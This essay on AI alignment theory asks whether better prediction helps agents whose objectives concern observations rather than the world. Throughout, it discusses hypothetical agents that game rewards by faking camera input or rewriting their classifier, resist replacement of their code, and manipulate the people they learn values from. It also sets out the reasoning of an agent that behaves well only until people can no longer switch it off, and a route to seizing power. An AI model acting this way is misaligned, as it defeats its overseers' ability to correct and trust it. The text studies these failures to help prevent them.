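# Does Greater Predictive Power Settle the Choice Between Objectives About Observations and Objectives About the World?

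## What separates an objective about observations from one about the world?

In AI theory, an agent is a system that takes in data from its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Its designers give it an objective, a function that scores outcomes and so ranks the agent's possible actions. They can base the score on the data the agent receives or on the state of the world outside it, including parts its sensors never detect. People usually want a machine to achieve something outside itself. *Environmental goals*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone who wants an apricot on a plate, while the agent gets a video feed of the room and a reward whenever a human observer presses a button.

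Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about whether better learning helps to close the gap between these two kinds of objective. Much of the argument concerns idealised agents that learn perfectly, because any problem that remains in such an agent must have another source, most likely its objective.

### The loop, the history and AIXI

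In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step $t$ the agent emits an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which contains an observation $o_t$ and sometimes a number, the reward $r_t$. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives a camera image as an example of an observation, with the reward as a separate real number. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the string $a_1e_1 \dots a_te_t$ the history, written $h$ here. The model defines an environment only as a rule that gives the probability of each string of percepts for each string of actions.

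AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the best-known ideal agent of this type. It joins a learner to a planner. The learner holds every computable environment as a hypothesis, that is, every environment that some computer program $q$ could simulate, and gives each program the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight, so short programs dominate, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. Programs whose output contradicts the history drop out, and in Hutter's account in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) this elimination is how AIXI learns. The planner then looks for the actions with the highest expected reward under the hypotheses that remain. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, print the whole agent in one line. With $T$ for the universal computer that runs the programs, it reads:

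$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, T(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would print a given string of percepts when fed a given string of actions. The square bracket holds the total reward in that string of percepts from the present step $k$ to a final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums represent the planning, which works backwards from $m$ to $k$, averaging over what the environment may send back and choosing the best action in each case.

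AIXI is not computable, a limit that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the big crux, so nobody can run it, but theorists still use it. Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a computer scientist who studies an abstract model to understand something that will also matter for programs one can run. AIXI suits this question because, as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) puts it, it is Bayes-optimal by definition, which means that no other agent does better on average, given AIXI's prior. Its objective is also explicit. The square bracket contains only rewards, which arrive through the same channel as the camera images.

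### Two kinds of objective

An observation-level objective is any function $u(h)$ that assigns a number to each possible history, so two worlds that produce the same history get the same score. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward sum with such a utility function and recover the usual discounted sum of rewards as a special case. Anja Heinisch had made a similar change years earlier in a forum post on AIXI.

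A world-level objective $U(w)$ is a function of the world $w$, meaning the world's full state or its full course over time, whether perceived or not. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a woman in Dominica who gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save a life in Africa, though she will probably never see the result.

*Stable Pointers to Value II*, a post by Abram Demski, illustrates the difference with a robot that has to build a bridge. Engineers train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) on footage of successful bridge-building and of other things. They use its output on the robot's camera feed as the score $u$, which is an observation-level objective. The world-level objective they had in mind is something like $U(w) = 1$ if a sound bridge spans the river and 0 if none does. The two ordinarily agree, but if the robot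 props a screen in front of its camera and plays a video of bridge-building, the frames look right and $u$ is at its maximum while $U$ is 0.

Cruder observation-level objectives depend only on what the agent sees at the moment. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* considers an agent that scores paperclips this way. The agent loses score whenever it looks away, even to make more paperclips, and its objective breaks when someone replaces or upgrades a sensor. Under such an objective, the bridge robot would also lose score if it turned its camera away to pick up a girder. An objective that uses the whole observation history can avoid this penalty for looking away. It could keep giving credit for a bridge that the robot saw an hour ago, require views from several sides, or withhold credit if the history shows the robot carrying a screen towards the lens.

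### Turning a goal about the world into a function of the history

All the way, in one sense. Suppose that a designer can write down $U(w)$ and also a prior, meaning a probability distribution over worlds, where each world fixes how likely the various observations are given the agent's actions. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into updated probabilities, and the designer averages $U$ under those:

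$$u(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$$

The result takes only the history as input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bridge robot's work so far gives a 0.5 chance of a sound bridge. The camera shows a bridge with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there is none. A frame with a bridge in it then raises the chance to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so $u(h) = 0.9$. Now suppose instead that the robot has laid no girders and has fixed a screen over its lens. The chance of a bridge was, say, 0.02 beforehand, and the frame would show a bridge whether or not one existed. The frame is therefore no evidence, and $u(h)$ stays at 0.02. The last frame is the same in both histories, but the scores differ because a history also records what the robot did.

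The translation preserves expected utility. For any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for each history, averaging $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$ over the histories that the policy produces gives the same number as averaging $U$ over the worlds, by the law of total expectation. An agent that maximises the translated $u$ therefore ranks its policies exactly as one that maximises $U$ with the same prior. Kosoy writes out this identity for a standard class of models with hidden states, and adds that regret, the shortfall against an agent that knew the true environment from the start, does not carry over in the same way.

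Conversely, a complete description of the world includes everything the agent has perceived, so any $u(h)$ is also a $U(w)$ that ignores the rest of the world. The dispute therefore cannot be about the function's input. Strictly by the definition, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$ and the classifier on the camera feed are both observation-level objectives, yet they treat the screen quite differently.

One difference is what the score is meant to track. The classifier judges only the frames, so a convincing enough video of a bridge scores as high as a real one. $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$ treats the frames as evidence about whether there is a bridge, so a video that the robot staged does not raise its score.

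The other difference is in who supplies $U$. The formula takes $U$ and the prior as given, and the designer needs both before the averaging can start. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, says that one can "just define" a utility function, and then admits that the phrase covers the really hard question of how to recognise and describe the patterns people value. Taylor et al. (2016) go through earlier attempts by Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard to have an AIXI-like agent learn a utility over world-states, and they list what the programmers would still have to specify:

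- the type of the world-state, meaning what a description of the world consists of;
- a prior over utility functions on those states;
- a model that relates utility functions, changes of state and observations to one another.

Given all of these, the ideal agent is easy to write down. Even the first item is hard to supply for AIXI, whose hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no shared ontology, that is, no common set of things and variables for describing the world. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a forum post about AIXI and utility functions, noted that the post's proposal assumes a utility function already defined for every computable ontology, whichever turns out to be correct.

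A reader of Heinisch's post doubted the whole enterprise, asking how one could tell a machine the difference between real and apparent utility when it has only sensory data. The translation partly answers this, since sensory data can count as evidence, as it did with the screen. But it can do so only where some possible history would let the machine distinguish the bridge from the fake. Where none would, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$ depends only on the prior, which the designer chose.

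### What a perfect learner knows

"Perfect" prediction can mean two things, and the arguments need different ones at different points. Write $\mu$ for the true environment and $\nu$ for the agent's model of it. Good prediction means that, for a history $h$, an action $a$ and a next percept $e$,

$$\nu(e \mid ha) = \mu(e \mid ha)$$

A learner is perfect along its path if the equation holds at every step of its actual history, for the actions it takes. It is perfect for every course of action if the equation holds under every policy, including those the agent never follows.

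Perfect prediction along the agent's own path differs most from perfect prediction for every course of action when the agent considers something it has never tried. Suppose the bridge robot has hauled steel for a year and has never put anything in front of its lens. Two hypotheses make the same predictions for every history without a screen. Under the first, a screen fills the frames with bridge. Under the second, the camera shuts down when anything blocks it, and the frames go black. The year of footage fits both equally well, so a learner that has predicted every frame correctly may hold either. If it holds the second, the robot will rate the screen as useless and keep building because of what it believes about the camera, not because of the merits of its objective. A learner that predicts perfectly for every course of action would know what a screen does without having tried one.

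Learners do generalise. AIXI's preference for short programs may favour the correct hypothesis about screens, and Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI may explore when it expects the information to bring more reward later. But neither is a guarantee. An argument that an agent knows how to control its inputs because it predicts perfectly therefore needs the stronger sense of perfection, at least for the actions that would give it that control.

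The stronger sense also requires the agent to distinguish more states of the world. Taylor et al. compare a room that contains a sandwich with a room where the system has put a printed picture of one in front of its camera. The immediate observations are the same, but the system would see different things if it moved the camera, so a model that predicts correctly for every course of action has to distinguish the two rooms. Such a model does not have to distinguish a delusion box, a device that feeds the agent false inputs whatever it does next, from the situation the box imitates.

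According to a proposition by Kosoy, two environments that produce the same distribution over histories under every policy are the same environment. A learner that predicts perfectly under every policy therefore knows its environment completely, provided that "environment" means a rule from actions to percepts, as it does in the interaction loop. This definition excludes anything in the world that makes no difference to any possible percept.

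### Realizability

A Bayesian learner can only shift weight among the hypotheses it started with. Theorists call a problem realizable if the true environment is among those hypotheses, with a prior probability above zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even when a problem isn't realizable, a Bayesian mixture's total predictive accuracy falls short of that of any hypothesis it contains by at most a fixed amount, the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. So AIXI predicts nearly as well as the best computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable.

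That guarantee covers only predictions. Without realizability, the weights may swing back and forth forever and the probabilities may be badly calibrated. The model may also poorly estimate latent variables, which are unobserved quantities it uses to explain observations, such as the position of a girder behind the camera. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) remarks that Bayesian agents typically function well only if it holds.

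Perfect learning is a strong assumption. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, gives a reason to doubt that it is fair even for AIXI, since a world that contains another AIXI is not computable. The assumption is harder still to justify for a physical agent, which is smaller than the world it has to model. This section therefore grants it only for the sake of argument. It gives the agent all the predictive success anyone could hope for, but leaves open what the agent would do with that success.

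### The claim and the opposing view

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether sufficiently capable agents that learn from rewards will always find ways to bypass their intended objectives by shortcutting the reward signal. The broader claim at issue here is that perfecting the learning of an agent with an observation-level objective makes it more dangerous, because it predicts better which actions control its own inputs, and does nothing to supply a world-level objective. On the opposing view, a good enough model of the world already represents the bridge, which makes a goal about it easy to state.

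## Why would better prediction make an observation-based agent more dangerous?

The robot that can put a screen in front of its own camera shows how the first half of the claim is supposed to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot scores 1 if its final frame shows a finished bridge and 0 if it doesn't. Honest building produces that frame with probability 0.70, because steel arrives late and welds fail. For simplicity, an unobstructed camera shows a bridge only if one stands. If the screen trick works, it produces the frame with probability 0.99. If it fails, the camera shuts down and the score is 0. Write $q$ for the robot's credence that the trick works, meaning the probability it gives to that. The two plans then have expected scores of

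$$\text{build: } 0.70 \qquad\qquad \text{screen: } 0.99\,q$$

and the robot switches to the screen once $q$ exceeds $0.70/0.99$, or about 0.71.

A robot with a poor model of cameras, such as one with $q = 0.3$, expects a score of about 0.30 from putting up the screen, so it keeps hauling steel. Its designers see the steel and may conclude that the objective is sound. If the trick works, a learner that predicts perfectly for every course of action has $q = 1$ and puts up the screen. Its expected score rises from 0.70 to 0.99, while the chance of a bridge falls from 0.70 to 0. For a robot that has the same model but values the bridge itself, the screen plan scores 0 whatever $q$ is, because it leaves the river without a bridge. Learning more about cameras therefore doesn't make the plan more attractive to that robot.

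So far the first robot is only useless. It does no harm by watching a film of a bridge, and somebody can take the screen away. The case for danger is that a person who might remove the screen lowers the robot's expected score, and a better model of the world also helps the robot predict what that person will do.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau generalized the screen in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* to a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. They split the environment into an inner part, where the bridge would be, and a box between the inner part and the agent. Every action has two components. One acts on the inner part, and the other is a program $d$ that the box applies to each observation $o$, so that the agent receives $d(o)$ instead of $o$. At the start, $d$ changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which of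 four agents, all variants of AIXI with different utility functions, would rewrite $d$.

The reward-seeking agent's utility is its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to deliver 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since the bound allows honest work full marks in any world without a box. The agent therefore switches at the latest when

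$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.70$, the threshold is about 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.71 in the screen example, where honest work earned only 0.70 in every case. The threshold approaches 1 as $\bar r$ does, so an agent that already does well by honest work may keep working honestly until it is nearly certain.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 once, when its observations first pass a fixed test, and each step of delay halves the value of that score. Suppose the shortest forgery that passes the test takes 3 steps and the honest route takes 10. The agent then uses the box whenever $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is under 1 per cent, and may use it at lower values. When the honest route is long and the forgery is quick, even a slight suspicion that a box exists is enough for the agent to use it.

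Ring and Orseau argue that the prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for every input it predicts correctly, would blind itself. It makes fewer errors learning that a box exists than learning exactly which complicated world lies behind it. Once worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence and stops looking at anything else. An agent whose only objective is accurate prediction can therefore lack any lasting interest in the world.

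The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has utility $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit the history, so it gains by ruling environments out. A sequence it wrote for itself rules out very little, because any environment with a box would have returned the same sequence. To lower $\rho(h)$ further, the agent has to see what the inner environment does, and the box hides that. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present these results as statements with supporting arguments, which they distinguish from theorems with proofs.

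The knowledge-seeker's objective, $-\rho(h)$, depends only on the history, so it is an observation-level objective by the definition used here. Yet it gives the agent no lasting reason to use the box. The translated objective $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$ also gives the staged video no credit, though for a different reason. The first half of the claim therefore applies only to observation-level objectives that an agent can satisfy with inputs of its own making, including rewards, fixed tests on the camera feed and counts of correct predictions. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general intelligence. It would at least stay in contact with the world, but $-\rho(h)$ gives it no reason to prefer a river with a bridge to one without.

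### From fooled sensors to self-protection

An agent with a delusion box risks nothing as long as nobody can interfere with it. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau removed that protection by placing the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

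They then worked through a special case in which the environment can change the reward-seeker's code only by replacing it with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. While the original code runs, the agent can set its reward to 1 at every step, so it earns 1 exactly when its code is intact. Its utility function is then the same as the survival agent's, and with full knowledge of the environment the two behave identically. The box can falsify the reward and still pass on everything else the agent sees, so the agent keeps watching for threats while it receives the false reward. Its original task now affects its actions only where the task bears on staying in operation.

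The goal-seeker faces a trade-off because it cannot see threats coming while it replaces its real observations with forged ones. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first seek a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Each of these requires a good model of its surroundings, and an agent that eliminates threats so it can safely forge its camera feed could endanger people.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* gives a reason to doubt that such an agent would get far. A system that only maximises expected reward may hijack its reward and then fail to become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. This objection applies to AIXI as Hutter defined it, which computes its actions from outside the world it predicts, but not to Ring and Orseau's second set-up, where the agent's actions affect its own code. A physical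 robot's computer is also part of the world that its camera can film. The objection is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the agent's model leaves out the agent itself, and better learning would tend to close that gap.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

Ring and Orseau assume that their learning agents have already explored enough to suspect that a delusion box exists. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to show why an agent would form that suspicion in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

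They begin by imagining that the designer has a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. After a while, at least two models fit the agent's record of rewards. On the distal model (distal meaning far from the agent), the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, it equals the number that the camera sees. The two numbers have always agreed in the past, so the agent can't tell from the record which model is correct.

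The agent can test the distal model by placing a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent plans to maximise the number the camera reads. If it had kept the distal model, it would have tried to improve the world, because the box is assumed to be accurate. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have avoided the problem. Here the reward is perfect, and the problem is in the physical channel that delivers it.

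An agent that has predicted perfectly only along its own path may hold either model. Running the experiment can take it from this weaker sense of perfect prediction to the stronger one, where that matters for controlling the reward. Whether an agent runs the experiment, and whether the result is catastrophic, depends on six assumptions.

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.* Cohen imagines a player who gets fifty rounds at each of a series of unfamiliar video games and has to guess early on what earns points. A policy for one narrow task may need no such guesses. Cohen grants this, and means the assumption for agents that have to work out new tasks as they come up.

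2. *The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so gives information its proper value.* Nothing forces an agent to do so. Cohen has designed one that doesn't, although he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, to produce agents that do.

3. *The agent has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model.* Cohen offers the main counterexample himself. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model with a planet, a computer and a reward circuit in it, so a rational agent wouldn't spend any time on the alternative. Designers might try to create such a bias by placing paper before the camera during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as void. The proximal model survives with a small amendment: reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. Cohen leaves open whether a long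 series of such moves could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

4. *The experiment is cheap.* This depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the bridge robot earns a fresh score every day and can give up one day's score, worth 0.70, to learn for certain whether the screen works. At $q = 0.01$, the answer is worth $0.01 \times 0.29 = 0.0029$ on each later day, so the test pays only if the robot cares about more than some 240 further days. A myopic agent, which counts just the next few rewards, would skip it, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent escapes the argument.

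5. *Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.* Cohen has in mind nothing less than taking over the world, and his interviewer objected that large groups of people have tried that and failed. Designers can also narrow the agent's options. Cohen describes a sealed room that contains the agent and a human operator, where the agent can only display text and the rewards it cares about stop before the operator leaves. If the engineering were good enough, he thinks, this assumption would probably be false in the room.

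6. *A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent at any game that it can win.* People might enlist other advanced systems to guard against it. Cohen answers that the guards would have the same motive, so the strongest agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own. His answer works only if the guards are themselves long-term reward maximisers, and a guard with a short horizon or a different objective might turn the offer down.

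If all six assumptions hold, little more is needed to get from a fooled camera to a disaster. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans will interfere, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter likewise write that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power to intervene in its reward. The conclusion depends on the agent valuing every increase in probability, however small. An agent that stopped once the 1 was very likely secure would have less reason to take everything.

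Cohen doubts that a milder version of the argument holds for agents of moderate ability. If people would notice the tampering and switch the agent off, tampering is a poor way to collect reward over the long term, and an agent that predicts this will leave the camera alone. Good behaviour at that stage is therefore weak evidence about the objective, because an agent that holds back for this reason would tamper once people could no longer intervene.

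### Agents that judge plans with their present objective

Changing how the agent scores its plans might remove the motive. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski distinguishes agents that predict the reward they will receive, as AIXI does, from what he calls observation-utility agents. Observation-utility agents apply their current evaluator, such as the bridge classifier, directly to the futures they foresee, rather than predicting what the evaluator will output later.

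The difference appears when the bridge robot can also leave the river as it is and rewrite the classifier so that it always outputs 1. The table gives each plan's expected score for three robots that share a perfect model, using the same invented numbers as before.

| Plan | Robot that predicts its reward | Robot that applies its present classifier | Robot that values the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
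| Build the bridge | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Put a screen before the camera | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Rewrite the classifier | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward-predicting robot rewrites its classifier, which is a case of wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because changing the design solves it. The robot in the middle column runs its current classifier on the frames it would see after the rewrite. Those frames show an empty river, so the plan scores nothing. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call the same principle current-RF optimization (RF for reward function) and present it as a way to avoid tampering with the reward function.

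The screen still scores 0.99 for that robot because its classifier evaluates only the frames. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) analyzes this problem with causal diagrams. When the reward is a separate signal, an agent gains by altering that signal and has no reason to falsify its other observations. When the designer computes the reward from the observations, the agent gains by corrupting those too.

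Engineers can also train the classifier on staged examples, with a television set in front of the camera and the label "not a bridge". Demski objects that they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed. Better prediction then does damage even though the objective hasn't changed, because each improvement in the model lets the planner search more of the possible histories for one that the classifier wrongly approves, and the classifier gets no better at rejecting them. Demski also considers applying the classifier to the states of the learned model instead of the frames, but this has its own difficulties.

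What Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading arises when the evaluator is itself uncertain about what people want and learns it from them. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this general type in 2011. *Value learners & wireheading* describes its rule of choice: it considers every possible future history $h'$, and weights utilities both by the chance of bringing that future about and by the beliefs about the right utility function that would hold if it came to pass. In symbols, it picks the action $a$ that maximises

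$$\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid ha) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h')\, U(h').$$

The inner sum lets the agent learn, but also lets it gain by steering what it will learn. Suppose a robot thinks a town is equally likely to want a bridge or a ferry, and it can provide a bridge with probability 0.70 and a ferry with probability 0.95. If it asks the town planner and complies, its expected utility is $0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.825$. If it can persuade the planner to tick "ferry", and its rule for $P(U \mid h')$ treats whatever the planner ticks as what the town wants, its expected utility is 0.95. A better model of the planner makes the persuasion easier.

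The remedy is a rule that takes into account how the evidence came about. If $P(U \mid h')$ treats a coaxed tick as no evidence, the odds stay even, the ferry plan is worth only 0.475, and the robot does better by asking honestly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls such a learning process uninfluenceable. It is impossible to manipulate and works much like Bayesian updating. The paper also describes an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password, but its incentives lead it to tell the user the password because it gets a reward for a correct entry. To design an uninfluenceable process, somebody has to supply a correct account of how the planner's ticks depend on the planner's wishes and on the robot's conduct.

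### What the argument depends on

The argument applies only if some way of controlling the inputs scores better than doing the task. If inspectors and a sealed camera housing cut the success rate of a working screen from 0.99 to 0.60, even a robot with $q = 1$ keeps building. More learning can then improve its conduct, since a robot that wrongly believed the screen's success rate was 0.99 would discover its mistake and go back to building. Better prediction is dangerous when a trick that scores better than building exists, because the agent becomes more likely to find it. Designers can remove the tricks they know of, but a learner that becomes more capable than they are may find others.

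Better planning can also make an agent more dangerous. Majha and colleagues tested agents on AIXIjs, a simulator in which a rough, computable version of AIXI moves around grids of 7 to 20 tiles a side. One tile replaces the reward signal with the largest whole number the program can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed this opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. This shows that greater capability can turn a harmless agent into one that tampers. It only weakly supports the claim about learning, though, because the experimenters increased the agents' planning horizon, not their ability to learn. With a reward that large, the outcome also follows almost by definition, as they more or less concede.

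The agent must also predict the results of actions it has never tried. Cohen's experiment shows how it could learn to do this, but Ring and Orseau describe agents that stop experimenting. In one of their environments, one action deletes the survival agent's program for a single step. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it will never find out if the environment later changes. A robot that avoided risks to its camera might likewise never learn that the screen works. A learner that is perfect in the stronger sense has no such gaps in its knowledge, so the first half of the claim is strongest for that learner, which nobody can build.

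Finally, the agent has to choose its actions by their effect on the signal. AIXI does so by definition, but some researchers deny that the systems people actually train pursue reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most of the reward hacking on record is benign, but they expect the pursuit of a fixed objective to tend towards catastrophe once capabilities are advanced enough.

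## Does the danger extend beyond idealised agents?

The screen works because the bridge robot's classifier evaluates the frames, not the river. But better prediction can also do harm without any sensor being fooled. Marklund and colleagues imagine a software agent that maintains the code for an energy grid and whose proxy objective depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. This part of the objective concerns the world and the agent achieves it, but the designer left something out. An agent that understood the grid less well might never have found this strategy.

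### How much a safe proxy has to contain

Marklund and colleagues formalise this worry in a theorem. A designer has a true reward function $r^*$, which assigns each outcome $o$ a value between −1 and 1. Since $r^*$ is too complex to write down, the designer gives the agent a proxy $\hat r$. The agent then learns the environment $\rho^*$ perfectly, meaning the probability of each outcome under every policy, and follows the policy with the highest expected $\hat r$. Both reward functions score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, which is what "consequentialist" means in the paper's title.

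Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or $r^*$. Their example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to $r^*$. Their example is the same robot made superintelligent, which rearranges the world until its camera images score highly on a random network. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the second robot obtains.

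The theorem therefore starts from the premise that competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is much worse than incompetence. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this premise but don't prove it. If the superintelligent robot left people about as well off as the incompetent one on the floor, the two baselines would be nearly equal and the result wouldn't matter.

Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy has to carry:

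$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the two functions, the number of bits of information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$. Any fixed-length message from which the agent could build $\hat r$ must be at least that long. On the right side, $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The other factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$.

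Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The divergence is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits},$$

and dividing by $10^{-6}$ gives about 2.3 million bits.

A special case in the paper explains the multiplication. All the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the environment makes exactly one group attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which one. Because the agent will choose the top-ranked outcome in the attainable group, about half of the million top-ranked outcomes have to be good, compared with one in a hundred outcomes picked at random. Improving the odds that much requires 2.33 bits per group.

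Marklund and colleagues call the amount of information prohibitive, but 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes. Each judgement about which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million judgements. Collecting them would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. The paper reaches a much larger figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to list millions or billions of outcomes. For the divergence alone to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The theorem holds whatever the numbers are, but whether the amount of information is prohibitive depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

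Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents of limited capability. They let the agent choose a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P_0$ spreads its weight evenly over the best uninformed policies. A small $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to $P_0$, and a large one lets it chase the proxy. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some $\lambda$ give an expected true reward above $V_0$. The only condition, when policies and outcomes are finite in number, is that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others. A moderately capable agent can therefore beat one that knows nothing, and also one that pursues an inadequate proxy without limit.

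The bridge robot that gave the screen a 0.3 chance of working was in this position by accident, because it knew enough to build the bridge but not enough to cheat. Theorem 3 proves that a suitable $\lambda$ exists but doesn't show how to find it. A designer who sets $\lambda$ too high may get the catastrophe, and one who sets it too low gives up some of the value.

### Outcomes as world states and as observations

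Under the paper's definitions, an outcome can be a state of the world or a stream of observations, such as the prompts, data and test logs that the coding agent in its example receives. The theorem covers both cases, so an agent with a good model of the world exploits errors in objectives about the world as well as in objectives about observations.

On the observation reading, however, outcomes are streams of observations, and the true reward is also a function of the outcome, so two worlds with the same stream have the same true reward. A staged video that exactly matched the footage of a real bridge would then count as success. The video can count as a failure only if outcomes are world states, in which case the bridge classifier is a proxy that ignores most of each state.

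On that reading, an observation-level objective is one of many proxies that may carry too little information. Its particular defect is that it cannot distinguish two worlds that produce the same history, however detailed it is. A world-level proxy could distinguish them, but it also needs a correct description of everything else that matters.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that people like a certain bridge would tell us nothing about whether they like the same bridge painted green. Real preferences generalise, and Marklund and colleagues allow for this in Theorem 2 by dividing the outcomes into cells, with one true reward throughout each cell and independent rewards between cells. The bound keeps its form, but $p$ is now the attainability of a cell, the chance that a capable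 agent can reach some outcome in it.

If a capable agent could reach even one cell with probability 0.9, the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2.6. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. In a deterministic environment, if all the outcomes in a cell are exactly equally attainable, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of them, and the factor of a million remains.

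That seems doubtful for a broad cell. "A sound bridge stands here and nobody got hurt" covers many variations in the paint, the weather and the date of completion, and an agent that can't bring about one variation may well be able to bring about another. But people care about some of these variations, so a cell this broad rarely has the same true reward throughout. The size of the bound depends on how finely people's preferences divide the outcomes, and the theorem takes that division as given.

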